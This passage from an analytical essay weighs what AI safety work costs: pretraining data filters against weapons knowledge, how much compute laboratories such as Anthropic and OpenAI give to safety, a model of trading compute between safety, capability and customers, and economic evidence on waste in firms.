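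Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic and got a smaller effect. Their filter lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its scores on general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly. When the team made the filter stricter, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

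This research is expensive because researchers have to train models from scratch to find out whether a filter works. In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six methods at recognising harmful documents in a trial set. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter.

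Mistakes in screening training data are also harder to fix than mistakes in a conversation filter. If a developer finds its list of forbidden subjects is too narrow, it can retrain and replace a small filter, but with screened training data it may have to train the whole model again. Sharma and colleagues cite this inflexibility as a drawback of screening.

### What legitimate users lose

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on unrelated tests, but those tests don't cover the work of the people most likely to be affected. They measured general knowledge on 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects and harmless biology on the high-school and college questions. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both scores because these subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material. A student revising for a school exam would probably notice no difference, but the tests cannot show whether a virologist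 would.

The questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to measure dangerous knowledge are themselves harmless, and cover subjects such as viral vectors, which doctors also use to deliver gene therapy. A model that scores near chance on these questions is safer for the public, but it may also be less useful to gene therapy researchers.

A virologist at least knows when a conversation filter has blocked her request, but a model trained on screened text may give her a worse answer, and she may not realise that anything is missing.

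O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation, or that a search tool might retrieve. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and argues that it won't hold up as models improve. Making an open model safe therefore costs more than screening its data, but nobody knows how much more because nobody has a method that works.

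Commercial developers could supply some of these figures but mostly don't publish them. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, complained about this in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological material from an open model's training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that no leading developer has given precise details of how much it removed or how well the filtering worked.

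### More precise ways to remove knowledge

Legitimate users would lose less if filters could separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. In a test that treated medicine as the unwanted subject, filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much training computation as unfiltered ones to reach the same level in medicine. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because a method that weakened with size would be of little use for commercial systems. But the test also shows how completely a badly aimed filter could remove a subject that millions of people ask about.

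Another approach is to keep the knowledge and control who can use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model on screened text, then give trusted users' copies access to a separate database of sensitive science. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented a method that confines such knowledge to particular modules of the model, which the developer can switch on or off. A hospital laboratory could then use the model with the virology module on, while the public used it with that module off.

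If this works, the only burden on legitimate users will be proving who they are. Anthropic hasn't tried it on its largest models or used it in any version of Claude, and has measured only how well the models it tested predict text. Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

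## Whether safety and capability draw on the same compute and staff

Anthropic's research on filters used chips and researchers that the company could have used to build stronger models. How much capability a laboratory gives up this way depends on how easily it can move chips and people between tasks, and on where the resources for safety come from. A chip moved to safety research might otherwise have been used to train a better model or to answer customers' questions.

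### What laboratories disclose about compute

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that US companies file before selling shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, so its safety research usually takes compute that other work could use. However, the company warns investors that some of its leased or dedicated equipment may suit it poorly if its needs change.

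*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) gives the following split for the first half of 2026. The last two rows are the outlet's estimates.

| Use | Compute spending ($bn) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | 2.38 | 27% |
| Free users, at most | 0.64 | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 5.93 | 66% |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6 per cent of the compute the company used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. In research that AI systems led, the share was about 12 per cent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* dates the week to 13–20 July 2026. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted as capability any compute that served both purposes equally, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads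 a quarter of work*. But the figures cover only one week, and Gan notes that they rely on best-effort labels.

If safety also took 6 per cent of research compute over the first half of the year, it used roughly $360 million, or 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute spending. To double that, the company would have to take either about 15 per cent of the compute that serves paying customers or only about 6 per cent of what the rest of its research and internal work uses.

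Figures for other companies are less detailed. Gan cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates don't separate safety from other spending.

Total spending on safety is also unclear. According to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express, Anthropic didn't disclose in its draft prospectus what it spends on safety research, but it did warn that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of the size of the conflict. thezvi reads the final version, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, as downplaying the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

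### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning AI much more intelligent than people. Because the pledge was based on compute already secured, the amount was fixed, and its share would shrink as the company's total compute grew.

Suppose that OpenAI set aside a fifth of its chips for safety on the day of the pledge and that its total compute then doubled every year. The reserved chips would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. Over the four years, they would have provided 3.7 per cent of the company's compute. A company could therefore keep this promise fully and still use a smaller share of its compute for safety than Anthropic seems to.

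OpenAI disbanded the team that was to use the compute in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune cited people familiar with the team that month in reporting that it never received the promised amount.

The most prominent agreement between AI companies and the US government includes no comparable commitment. Six AI and chip companies signed this voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and Gan points out that it sets no compute aside for safety research.

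### Gan's model of a laboratory's compute

Gan asks what a laboratory gives up when it moves compute to safety. The model covers a hypothetical 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The laboratory divides its compute three ways:

x + s + i = 1

where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research, and i the share that serves customers. The starting shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent.

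Capability advances at the speed

φ × √(x × K)

where K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ is the productivity of the AI model that helps with the research, which rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, a laboratory that halves its research share still works at 71 per cent of its former speed.

If total compute never grew, the slower laboratory would need 18 × √2 = 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. With compute doubling every six months, research speed for a given share doubles every twelve, and the laboratory finishes in the month T that satisfies

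2^(T/12) − 1 = √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

This gives T = 22.1, a delay of only 4.1 months, because the laboratory does more of its work later, when it has more chips. The productivity term φ drops out of the calculation because it depends on how far research has advanced, not on the date.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later danger. Relative to the starting rate, the laboratory learns at the speed

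½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn by studying the models that customers already use. Doubling the share of compute dedicated to safety from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up this learning by about a fifth.

The benefit to customers also rises with the square root of the compute used to serve them. The table applies these formulas to larger safety shares, with all the extra compute coming from one source or the other.

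| Safety share | Speed of safety learning | Delay if capability research gives up the compute | Loss of service value before completion if customers give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | none | none |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.6 months | 5.7% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 2.1 months | 18.4% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 4.1 months | 33.3% |

Because research has diminishing returns, each further gain in safety learning requires a larger sacrifice than the last, even if every chip suits every use equally well. The textbook frontier also curves, but because resources are specialised.

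### Taking compute from customers

AI laboratories sell services as well as working on safety and capability. If a laboratory takes the compute for safety from its customer services, this doesn't delay any advance in capability. A trade-off curve that shows only safety and capability omits this possibility.

In Gan's main case, a regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe but won't let customers lose more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the shares stay constant throughout, the laboratory can raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 per cent by cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 per cent.

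The laboratory does better if it spends heavily on safety at the start. In the best schedule that Gan found, safety's share of compute starts above a third and falls back to 5 per cent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose less this way because the services they give up are worth less early on, when models are weaker and chips are scarcer. Knowledge gained early also protects against nearly all of the later danger.

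Even though the laboratory's capability dates don't change, the model implies that it would have finished about a month earlier if it had moved the same 9.8 points of compute from customers to capability research instead. Gan rules out that option by capping the research share at 50 per cent.

The other weak point is that revenue from customers pays for the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue using at most $2.38 billion of compute to serve paying customers. If revenue fell in proportion, taking away 15 per cent of that compute would cost the company about $2.4 billion in revenue over six months. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a company with more demand than it can serve can raise prices or turn away the least valuable work.

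Gan's model holds total compute fixed, since laboratories buy most of it years ahead. The assumption is reasonable over 18 months. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and thezvi puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion. The assumption is much less reliable over five years, because a laboratory that sells less will eventually buy fewer chips. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, which it can't pay for from its current funds.

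### When it is cheaper to slow capability research

Slowing capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models. Gan can therefore compare the two sources by how much danger each removes for the same loss of service to customers.

Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each new level of capability, but it also keeps the laboratory at each level for longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. At the allocation Gan tests, the extra time for safety research matters more. Moving a unit of compute to safety reduces danger by 25 per cent more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

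Half of the laboratory's chips become free once capability research is complete. What customers lose from a delay depends on how many of those chips they can use. If they can use all of them at once, each month of delay keeps a great deal of compute from them. If they can't use any, they only go without the finished model's better quality.

| Share of compute customers can use after completion | Danger removed per unit of service lost, compute from customers | Danger removed per unit of service lost, compute from capability research |
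|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers are a cheaper source of safety compute than capability research if they can use more than the break-even share of 63.5 per cent, and a more expensive source if they can use less.

The threshold depends on how much safety the regulator wants, because each further loss of compute hurts customers more than the last. Once the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30 per cent of their services over the period, taking additional safety compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if they could use every free chip afterwards.

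The threshold also depends on how much compute already goes to research. If research gets 65 per cent of compute instead of 50, taking one percentage point from it delays completion by 0.09 months instead of 0.11, and the threshold rises to 97.4 per cent. When research gets more than 64 per cent, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller delay, however much customers can use.

Gan applies this to Anthropic. Since at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Excluding free users lowers the minimum to 66 per cent. If 6 per cent of that is safety research, excluding it lowers the minimum to about 62 per cent, just below the point at which Gan's conclusion would change.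 The 62 per cent still includes Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude. Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64 per cent.

The assumed relationship between compute and the value of services matters even more. If value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold is 239.9 per cent, so research should always be the better use of compute. If it rises with the three-quarter power, the threshold is 42.9 per cent, and serving customers should be the better use even if they could use no extra compute later. Estimates of how AI customers respond to prices favour the fourth-root case, but they describe short-run behaviour, and businesses may adapt more over several years. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for giving an answer for a particular company.

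### Where the risk figures come from

In the main case, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI starts at 75 per cent. Taking compute from customers lowers it to 57.7 per cent if the shares of compute stay constant, and to 51.0 per cent if safety gets a large share early on.

These figures depend on judgments, including the 75 per cent, that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 per cent. Because Gan assumed that safety research works, the model cannot serve as evidence that it does. The starting shares, the square roots and the tenfold rise in research productivity are also assumptions.

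With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the best schedule of safety spending lowers it to about 14 per cent. The threshold stays at 63.5 per cent because it depends on how the two sources of compute compare, not on the overall level of danger. If safety research were a tenth as productive as assumed, the threshold would fall to 38.2 per cent. The extra months of exposure would then outweigh the extra knowledge, so slowing capability research would remove less danger than taking the compute from customers.

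### How spillovers change the allocation

So far the model treats safety research as useless for capability. Gan then tests a version in which each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does:

effective research share = x + 0.2s

If a laboratory moves 10 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, it finishes 1.3 months late, or 1.0 month late if the safety research also advances capability. If it takes the compute from serving customers instead, it finishes about a week early. Safety research then has a negative alignment tax in capability, but customers get less compute.

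With the same compute shares, spillovers raise the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent, because dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. But customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they gave up. A regulator that knew about the spillovers could therefore take even more compute for safety without exceeding the limit on lost services.

Gan estimates the value of this knowledge by testing 13 versions of how safety research might work. The regulator must set the compute shares before learning which version is true. With the 11.5 per cent limit, risk is at most 0.15 percentage points above the lowest achievable level in the ten versions without spillovers, but up to 5.9 points above it in the three with them. Laboratories would therefore help regulators more by measuring spillovers than by refining their estimates of how productive safety research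 is. Anthropic's report doesn't measure spillovers, since it classes work as capability when it serves both aims equally.

### Whether researchers are interchangeable

Staff can't always switch tasks as quickly as chips, which can be reassigned within hours. Anthropic's report covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute, but it doesn't say how many staff work on safety. So any estimate of how much staff time safety takes from capability work has to be based on the kinds of work involved.

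Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building an advanced model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Much of this skill carries over to safety work, since an engineer who can keep a training run going on thousands of chips can do the same for a safety experiment. Research skill probably carries over less well. Someone who has spent years making training more efficient may need months to learn how to test a model for deception.

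If a laboratory moves ten capability researchers to safety, and they are half as productive there as experienced safety researchers, it loses ten people's work on capability and gains the safety work of five experienced researchers. Each unit of safety work then displaces twice as much capability work as it would if the ten were already experienced in safety, though this loss shrinks as they learn.

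Employing some safety specialists takes almost nothing away from capability research. A biologist who tests weapons filters would contribute little to a model's programming skills, and some safety researchers would probably leave if moved to capability work. Their salaries noticeably reduce capability research only when the laboratory is short of money.

Compute is increasingly the main cost. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, as saying that his team's compute costs far more than its employees. If that also holds for safety teams, headcount will understate spending on an experiment that needs thousands of chips and overstate the importance of one that needs only a few people.

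### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI can do safety research, a laboratory can do more of it without hiring anyone. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 with nine AI agents working in parallel. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents received a safety research problem, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week.

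The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, much less than a skilled researcher costs, but it doesn't include the time of the people who chose and prepared the problem. The agents also worked on only one problem, which had a clear numerical score. Many safety problems lack such a score. For example, there is not yet one that shows whether a much more capable model would deceive its developer.

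Despite such results, people still seem to be scarcer than compute for small safety projects. The $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in six months would pay for about 20,000 projects of this size. The company would run out of well-posed problems, and of people to check the answers, long before it used up that compute. Compute is more likely to be the limit for experiments that involve training or repeatedly running the largest models.

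Evidence suggests that both staff and chips limit the pace of AI research as a whole. According to a summary by Globaia, METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Since help with researchers' work raised the pace so much, their time must have been a serious constraint. METR also found that AI was mainly assisting researchers and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

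Further savings of researchers' time should bring smaller gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, and reads a statement by Anthropic as implying a figure closer to 40 times. The balance between labour and compute is therefore very uncertain, but on either figure progress rises much less than labour does, presumably in part because faster researchers still have to wait for chips.

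In one week of data from Anthropic, safety's share of compute was twice as high in AI-led research as in research overall. This is consistent with a gradual shift towards AI labour in safety work, but one week can't establish a trend. If the shift continues, safety and capability will compete more directly, because the same chips can run an agent that looks for flaws in a model or one that improves the next model. A laboratory could then double its safety research in an afternoon instead of spending months on hiring, and reverse the change just as quickly when a rival released a better product.

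## What economists have found about waste in firms

A laboratory that uses its chips and staff badly could do more safety research without taking anything from capability research. This is the argument from waste, and it has four premises:

1. Firms get less from their resources than the production frontier allows.
2. Better processes can recover part of the loss.
3. Recovering it costs less than it yields.
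4. The firm uses what it recovers for safety.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and staff time and wastes 20 of them. A new process recovers 8 units and takes 2 to run, which leaves 6. If all 6 go to safety, the laboratory does as much capability research as before.

The main objection is that the laboratory could have used those 6 units for capability, so the extra safety still has an opportunity cost. It applies to any resource that a firm recovers and can use as it likes, such as chips, money or working hours.

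It is weaker against changes that improve safety and output in a single step. *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (Leibenstein, 1966) describes experiments during and after the First World War in which factories often produced more in total when they cut the working day from ten hours to eight. With longer hours, they had lost a disproportionate amount of time to absence and accidents. An owner who shortened the day got more goods and fewer injuries, and had no spare resource to divide between the two. The gain has a limit, since output must fall once the day gets short enough. But few owners looked for it, and the shorter day came mostly from unions and national laws.

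The argument from waste is therefore strongest where a safety measure also reduces the waste. In other cases it needs the fourth premise, which depends on what the firm's owners want rather than how well they run it.

### Leibenstein's theory and Stigler's reply

When Leibenstein wrote, economists mostly studied a different kind of inefficiency, in which an economy makes the wrong mix of goods but makes each one well. A laboratory would be inefficient in this sense if it divided its resources badly between safety and capability but wasted none. Leibenstein collected estimates of these losses and found them tiny. In one estimate, monopoly cost the United States 0.07 per cent of national income, and none of the estimates for tariffs exceeded 1 per cent.

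The arithmetic explains why. When a monopoly raises its price, the economy loses only part of the value of the goods that customers stop buying. As a share of national income, the loss is roughly

½ × price rise × fall in sales × share of the economy affected

If monopolies make up half the economy, charge 8 per cent too much and sell 12 per cent less as a result, the loss is 0.24 per cent of national output. If the same firms, with no rivals, also let their costs rise by 5 per cent, the extra loss is about 2.5 per cent, ten times as much, because it applies to everything they make. Leibenstein called this second kind of loss X-inefficiency.

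Leibenstein described two petroleum refineries in Egypt that stood less than half a mile apart. For years, labour productivity at one was nearly double that at the other. The less productive refinery began to improve quickly under new management, with the same workers. He also drew on cases in which the International Labour Organization sent advisers to factories in seven countries, where they rearranged machines, changed working methods and controlled waste without buying new equipment. The labour needed for each unit fell by 5 per cent at a Thai cigarette maker and by 50 per cent at a Burmese workshop that moulded railway brake shoes. In Britain, a study of 600 consulting jobs found an average productivity gain of 53 per cent. The study covered jobs with measurable results, which may favour the successes, and Leibenstein called his evidence "spotty".

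His explanation is that a firm can buy an employee's time but can't specify in a contract how hard or carefully the employee will work, and that no one knows exactly how much a given set of people and machines could produce. If competition is weak, managers and workers can take some of the firm's potential profit as an easier life.

Leibenstein also showed how a whole industry could remain wasteful. In his model, firms judge their own costs by the industry's average in the previous period. A simplified version with invented numbers is

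a firm's cost this year = 30 + 0.6 × industry average last year

If average cost starts at 100, it falls to 90, then 84, then 80.4, and eventually settles at 75. If the lowest attainable cost is 60, every firm ends up 25 per cent above it, with no sign that it is doing badly. A firm that reached 60 could undercut the rest, but only if it could grow fast enough to take their customers.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, criticised the theory in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976). He argued that workers who produce more by working harder give up ease they valued, so the firm has exchanged one good for another. He also argued that a manager who doesn't know about a better method has to spend time and money to learn about it. In *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), Leibenstein summarised this criticism as the claim that X-efficiency is an illusion and really a matter of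 ignorance and mistakes.

Stigler's reply is a serious problem for the third premise. If a laboratory saved a tenth of its compute by making engineers justify every large experiment in advance, its accounts would show the saved compute but not the evenings engineers spend writing justifications or the good ideas they drop because the form is too long.

But a critic can also use the reply to explain away any result. Some of the factories in India and Pakistan that had improved with the International Labour Organization's help had gone back to their old methods when the advisers returned a year or more later. Leibenstein took this as proof that the managers lacked motivation. It also fits Stigler's view, on which the managers had tried the new methods and found them more trouble than they were worth.

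Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, noted that Stigler had presented no evidence that X-inefficiency doesn't exist. Roger Frantz, an economist who defends Leibenstein's theory, agreed with Perelman on this point in a letter to the journal. Peped's *What is X efficiency?* (2016), a short essay on the dispute, sides with Stigler in preferring specific explanations to a vague idea of waste. It points out that economists then have to work out how managers' and workers' incentives produce the differences in cost, and that this work is unfinished.

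The largest body of evidence since then comes from studies that compare firms with the best performers in their industry. They calculate

efficiency = actual output ÷ best attainable output from the same inputs

Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, puts the average efficiency score at about 0.8 across many industries and countries. A firm with this score could produce 25 per cent more with the same inputs, since 100 is a quarter more than 80, though Frantz gives the figure as 20 per cent. Scores often rise when firms come under pressure. The average for Greek banks rose from 0.62 in 1993 to 0.90 in 2005, while the country was deregulating its banks and joining the euro.

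These scores are weak evidence for the first premise. Whatever the researchers can't explain ends up in the efficiency score, so a bank with poorer customers can look badly run. But if even the best firms are wasteful, the measured frontier is too low and every score is too high. The method also needs data on many similar firms, which nobody has for leading AI laboratories.

### Indian weavers and Pakistani football makers

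Experiments give a clearer answer because researchers can offer a better process to randomly chosen firms and see what happens. In the best-known experiment, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered free management consulting to large Indian textile firms (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 firms that wove cotton cloth (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, *Do Management Interventions Last?*, World Bank note, 2018). The consultants diagnosed problems at every plant they studied but helped only the treatment plants fix them.

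The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a record of such trials, notes that firms given only a diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clear divisions of responsibility. Firms that got help adopting them cut defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Their output rose by 9.4 per cent and their productivity by 16.6 per cent, which added about $325,000 to yearly profits. The consultants said a paying client would have spent around $250,000 on the work, which the added profit would have repaid in about nine months.

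This strongly supports the first three premises, with two reservations. The price leaves out the time of the firm's own directors, which is the sort of cost Stigler had in mind. The estimate also comes from only a few firms and isn't very stable. An earlier working paper by Bloom and colleagues, from 2011, put the productivity gain at 11 per cent.

The experiment does not support the fourth premise. Within three years, the firms that received help had opened more plants. Nobody asked these firms to spend their gains on anything else, and they used the gains to grow, as we would expect if the central objection is right.

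Bloom and colleagues found that the owners hadn't done any of this before mainly because they lacked information. Badly managed firms stayed in business despite competition because better firms had too few managers to expand quickly and take their place. A firm could therefore waste a lot and survive for years, much as in Leibenstein's model.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment and found that the original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The reasons firms gave most often were that managers had left or that directors had no time. Stigler could count the directors' lack of time as a real cost. Losing a practice because a manager left looks more like waste, since the firm probably didn't drop it for lack of value.

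Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. So even a profitable process can stay within one firm for nine years. It is less clear how much the firms still gained from the practices they kept. Bloom and colleagues found that the treated firms were using more looms and fewer workers, but neither difference was statistically significant.

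*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan where many firms make footballs. The researchers invented a cutting tool that wasted less of the main raw material and gave it to randomly chosen firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to gain, yet after 15 months few were using it, and a lack of information wasn't the problem.

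The researchers suspected the way firms paid their workers. Cutters and printers typically earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and the new tool slowed them down at first. A cutter who works a tenth more slowly while learning to use it loses a tenth of his pay, while the owner keeps everything the tool saves. The owner would ask the cutter whether the tool works, and the cutter has a good reason to say that it doesn't.

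Atkin and colleagues tested this by offering one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they had mastered the tool. The payment was small for the firm but significantly increased adoption. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by a network of researchers who run such experiments, adds that which firms adopted the tool wasn't explained by worker or manager ability, firm size or the quality of the firm's footballs.

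A firm can miss out on profit even when its owner already has a better tool, because the people who would have to change their habits aren't the people who would gain. Fixing this may cost little, but someone first has to work out whose incentives are preventing the change.

### Factories that became safer without producing less

Unlike those two experiments, one that Boudreau ran in Bangladesh's garment industry was about safety. The law there requires factories to have safety committees, but the authorities enforce it poorly. Boudreau worked with 29 multinational clothing buyers that had committed to enforce the rule on their suppliers (Boudreau 2024, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*). The experiment lasted nearly a year and covered 84 factories, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*.

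Enforcement improved compliance, safety and workers' ability to raise concerns. Boudreau found no drop in wages, employment or labour productivity. Productivity didn't rise either, so the finding doesn't show that safety paid for itself. It also leaves out what the buyers spent on enforcement.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, got a similar result in California. The state's safety regulator chose some workplaces at random for inspection, and the researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no damage to the firms' sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or chances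 of survival.

Compensation costs don't include what a firm pays to fix a hazard, so the 26 per cent isn't a net saving. A study of this size could also miss a small loss of sales. But the effect on injuries has held up in a larger trial of federal inspections. The inspection programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same three researchers reported that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 per cent.

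These studies partly answer the central objection. The uninspected workplaces were free to put the same time and money into production, but their sales were no better. The resources spent on safety therefore seem likely to have produced little if owners had used them as they otherwise would have. The best possible use could have produced more. An owner who hired Bloom's consultants and put every gain into output would presumably have outproduced both groups, but very few owners would have done that.

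In both places, someone outside the firm insisted on safety. Without that pressure, the Indian weavers had put their gains into new plants. The fourth premise may therefore describe firms reasonably well only when a customer or an inspector is watching them.

In Boudreau's study, safety improved most in the factories that already had better management. Factories with worse management didn't improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. It seems that a factory needs competent managers to turn a demand for safety into safer work. A firm that wastes a great deal may be too disorganised to recover any of it, even though a simple version of the argument from waste implies that such a firm has the most to gain because it has the most slack.

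### Regulation that pays for itself

Economists have argued for thirty years about whether rules can make firms better off. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), the business scholar Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that environmental rules can. They regard pollution as waste, since a factory that pours chemicals into a river has paid for those chemicals. In their view, a well-designed rule makes managers look at losses they had ignored, and the resulting improvements may save more than the rule costs.

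Porter and van der Linde cite a study of 181 waste-prevention projects at 29 chemical plants, only one of which raised costs overall. Of the 38 projects with payback data, nearly two thirds paid for themselves within six months. The weakness of this evidence is that the companies chose the projects. Managers will usually carry out projects that look profitable, but a rule may also require ones that don't.

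Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in the same journal issue with *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995). Their theoretical point is the constraint argument applied to profit. If a cleaner process made more money, a firm could have adopted it without the rule. They accepted that firms sometimes miss such chances, but doubted that this happens often enough to matter, and saw little reason to expect regulators to spot what managers had overlooked.

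When economists asked managers at several of the companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised, the managers said that a particular rule had occasionally paid for itself, but that environmental regulation as a whole was a significant net cost. Government figures for 1992 put American spending on pollution control at roughly $100 billion and the savings that firms reported from it at less than $2 billion. Firms have a motive to understate such savings, and they may not connect a better process with the rule that prompted it, but the true savings would have to be about fifty times the reported ones for the rules to have cost nothing.

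Most later reviews take a position between the two sides. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) found fairly clear evidence that environmental rules lead firms to innovate. It found mixed evidence on whether the innovation leaves firms better off overall, with more support in the newer studies. Dechezleprêtre and Sato were less hopeful in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), concluding that the benefits of the innovation don't seem to outweigh the costs to firms that must comply. They also found that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity was small compared with the effects of other forces on these industries.

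Safety is not free, but its costs are small and partly offset, so not every dollar spent on compliance is lost to production.

Investments that are predicted to save money can lose it instead. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018), Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram measured the savings from home insulation and new furnaces, using a sample of about 30,000 households in Michigan. They encouraged a random group to apply for a government programme that did the work for free, then compared energy bills. For every $100 that households saved, the work had cost about $200, and engineers had predicted savings of more than $300. The programme lost money even after the researchers counted the benefits of lower emissions.

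The households weren't using the savings to keep their homes warmer, so that doesn't explain the shortfall. *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) studied the causes of the shortfall in a similar programme in Illinois. Errors in the engineers' models could account for up to 41 per cent of it, and differences in workmanship for 43 per cent.

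The Michigan programme also shows how large the unmeasured inconvenience can be. Fowlie and her colleagues sent people door to door, made phone calls and helped with the forms, but only about 6 per cent of the households they encouraged had the work done. Many of the other 94 per cent had probably decided that several visits from inspectors and builders weren't worth the trouble, and given the real savings, they may have been right. An outsider who saw only the engineers' predictions would have called the whole 94 per cent wasteful.

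People who claim that a laboratory could recover a fifth of its compute are usually relying on an estimate that nobody has checked against measurements, as the Michigan engineers were when they predicted the savings from insulation. The comparison is imperfect because the Michigan evidence is about insulating households, not managing firms.

### Which of these conditions hold at AI laboratories

Nobody has run an experiment like Bloom's in an AI laboratory. The next best approach is to compare AI laboratories with the firms that missed available gains.

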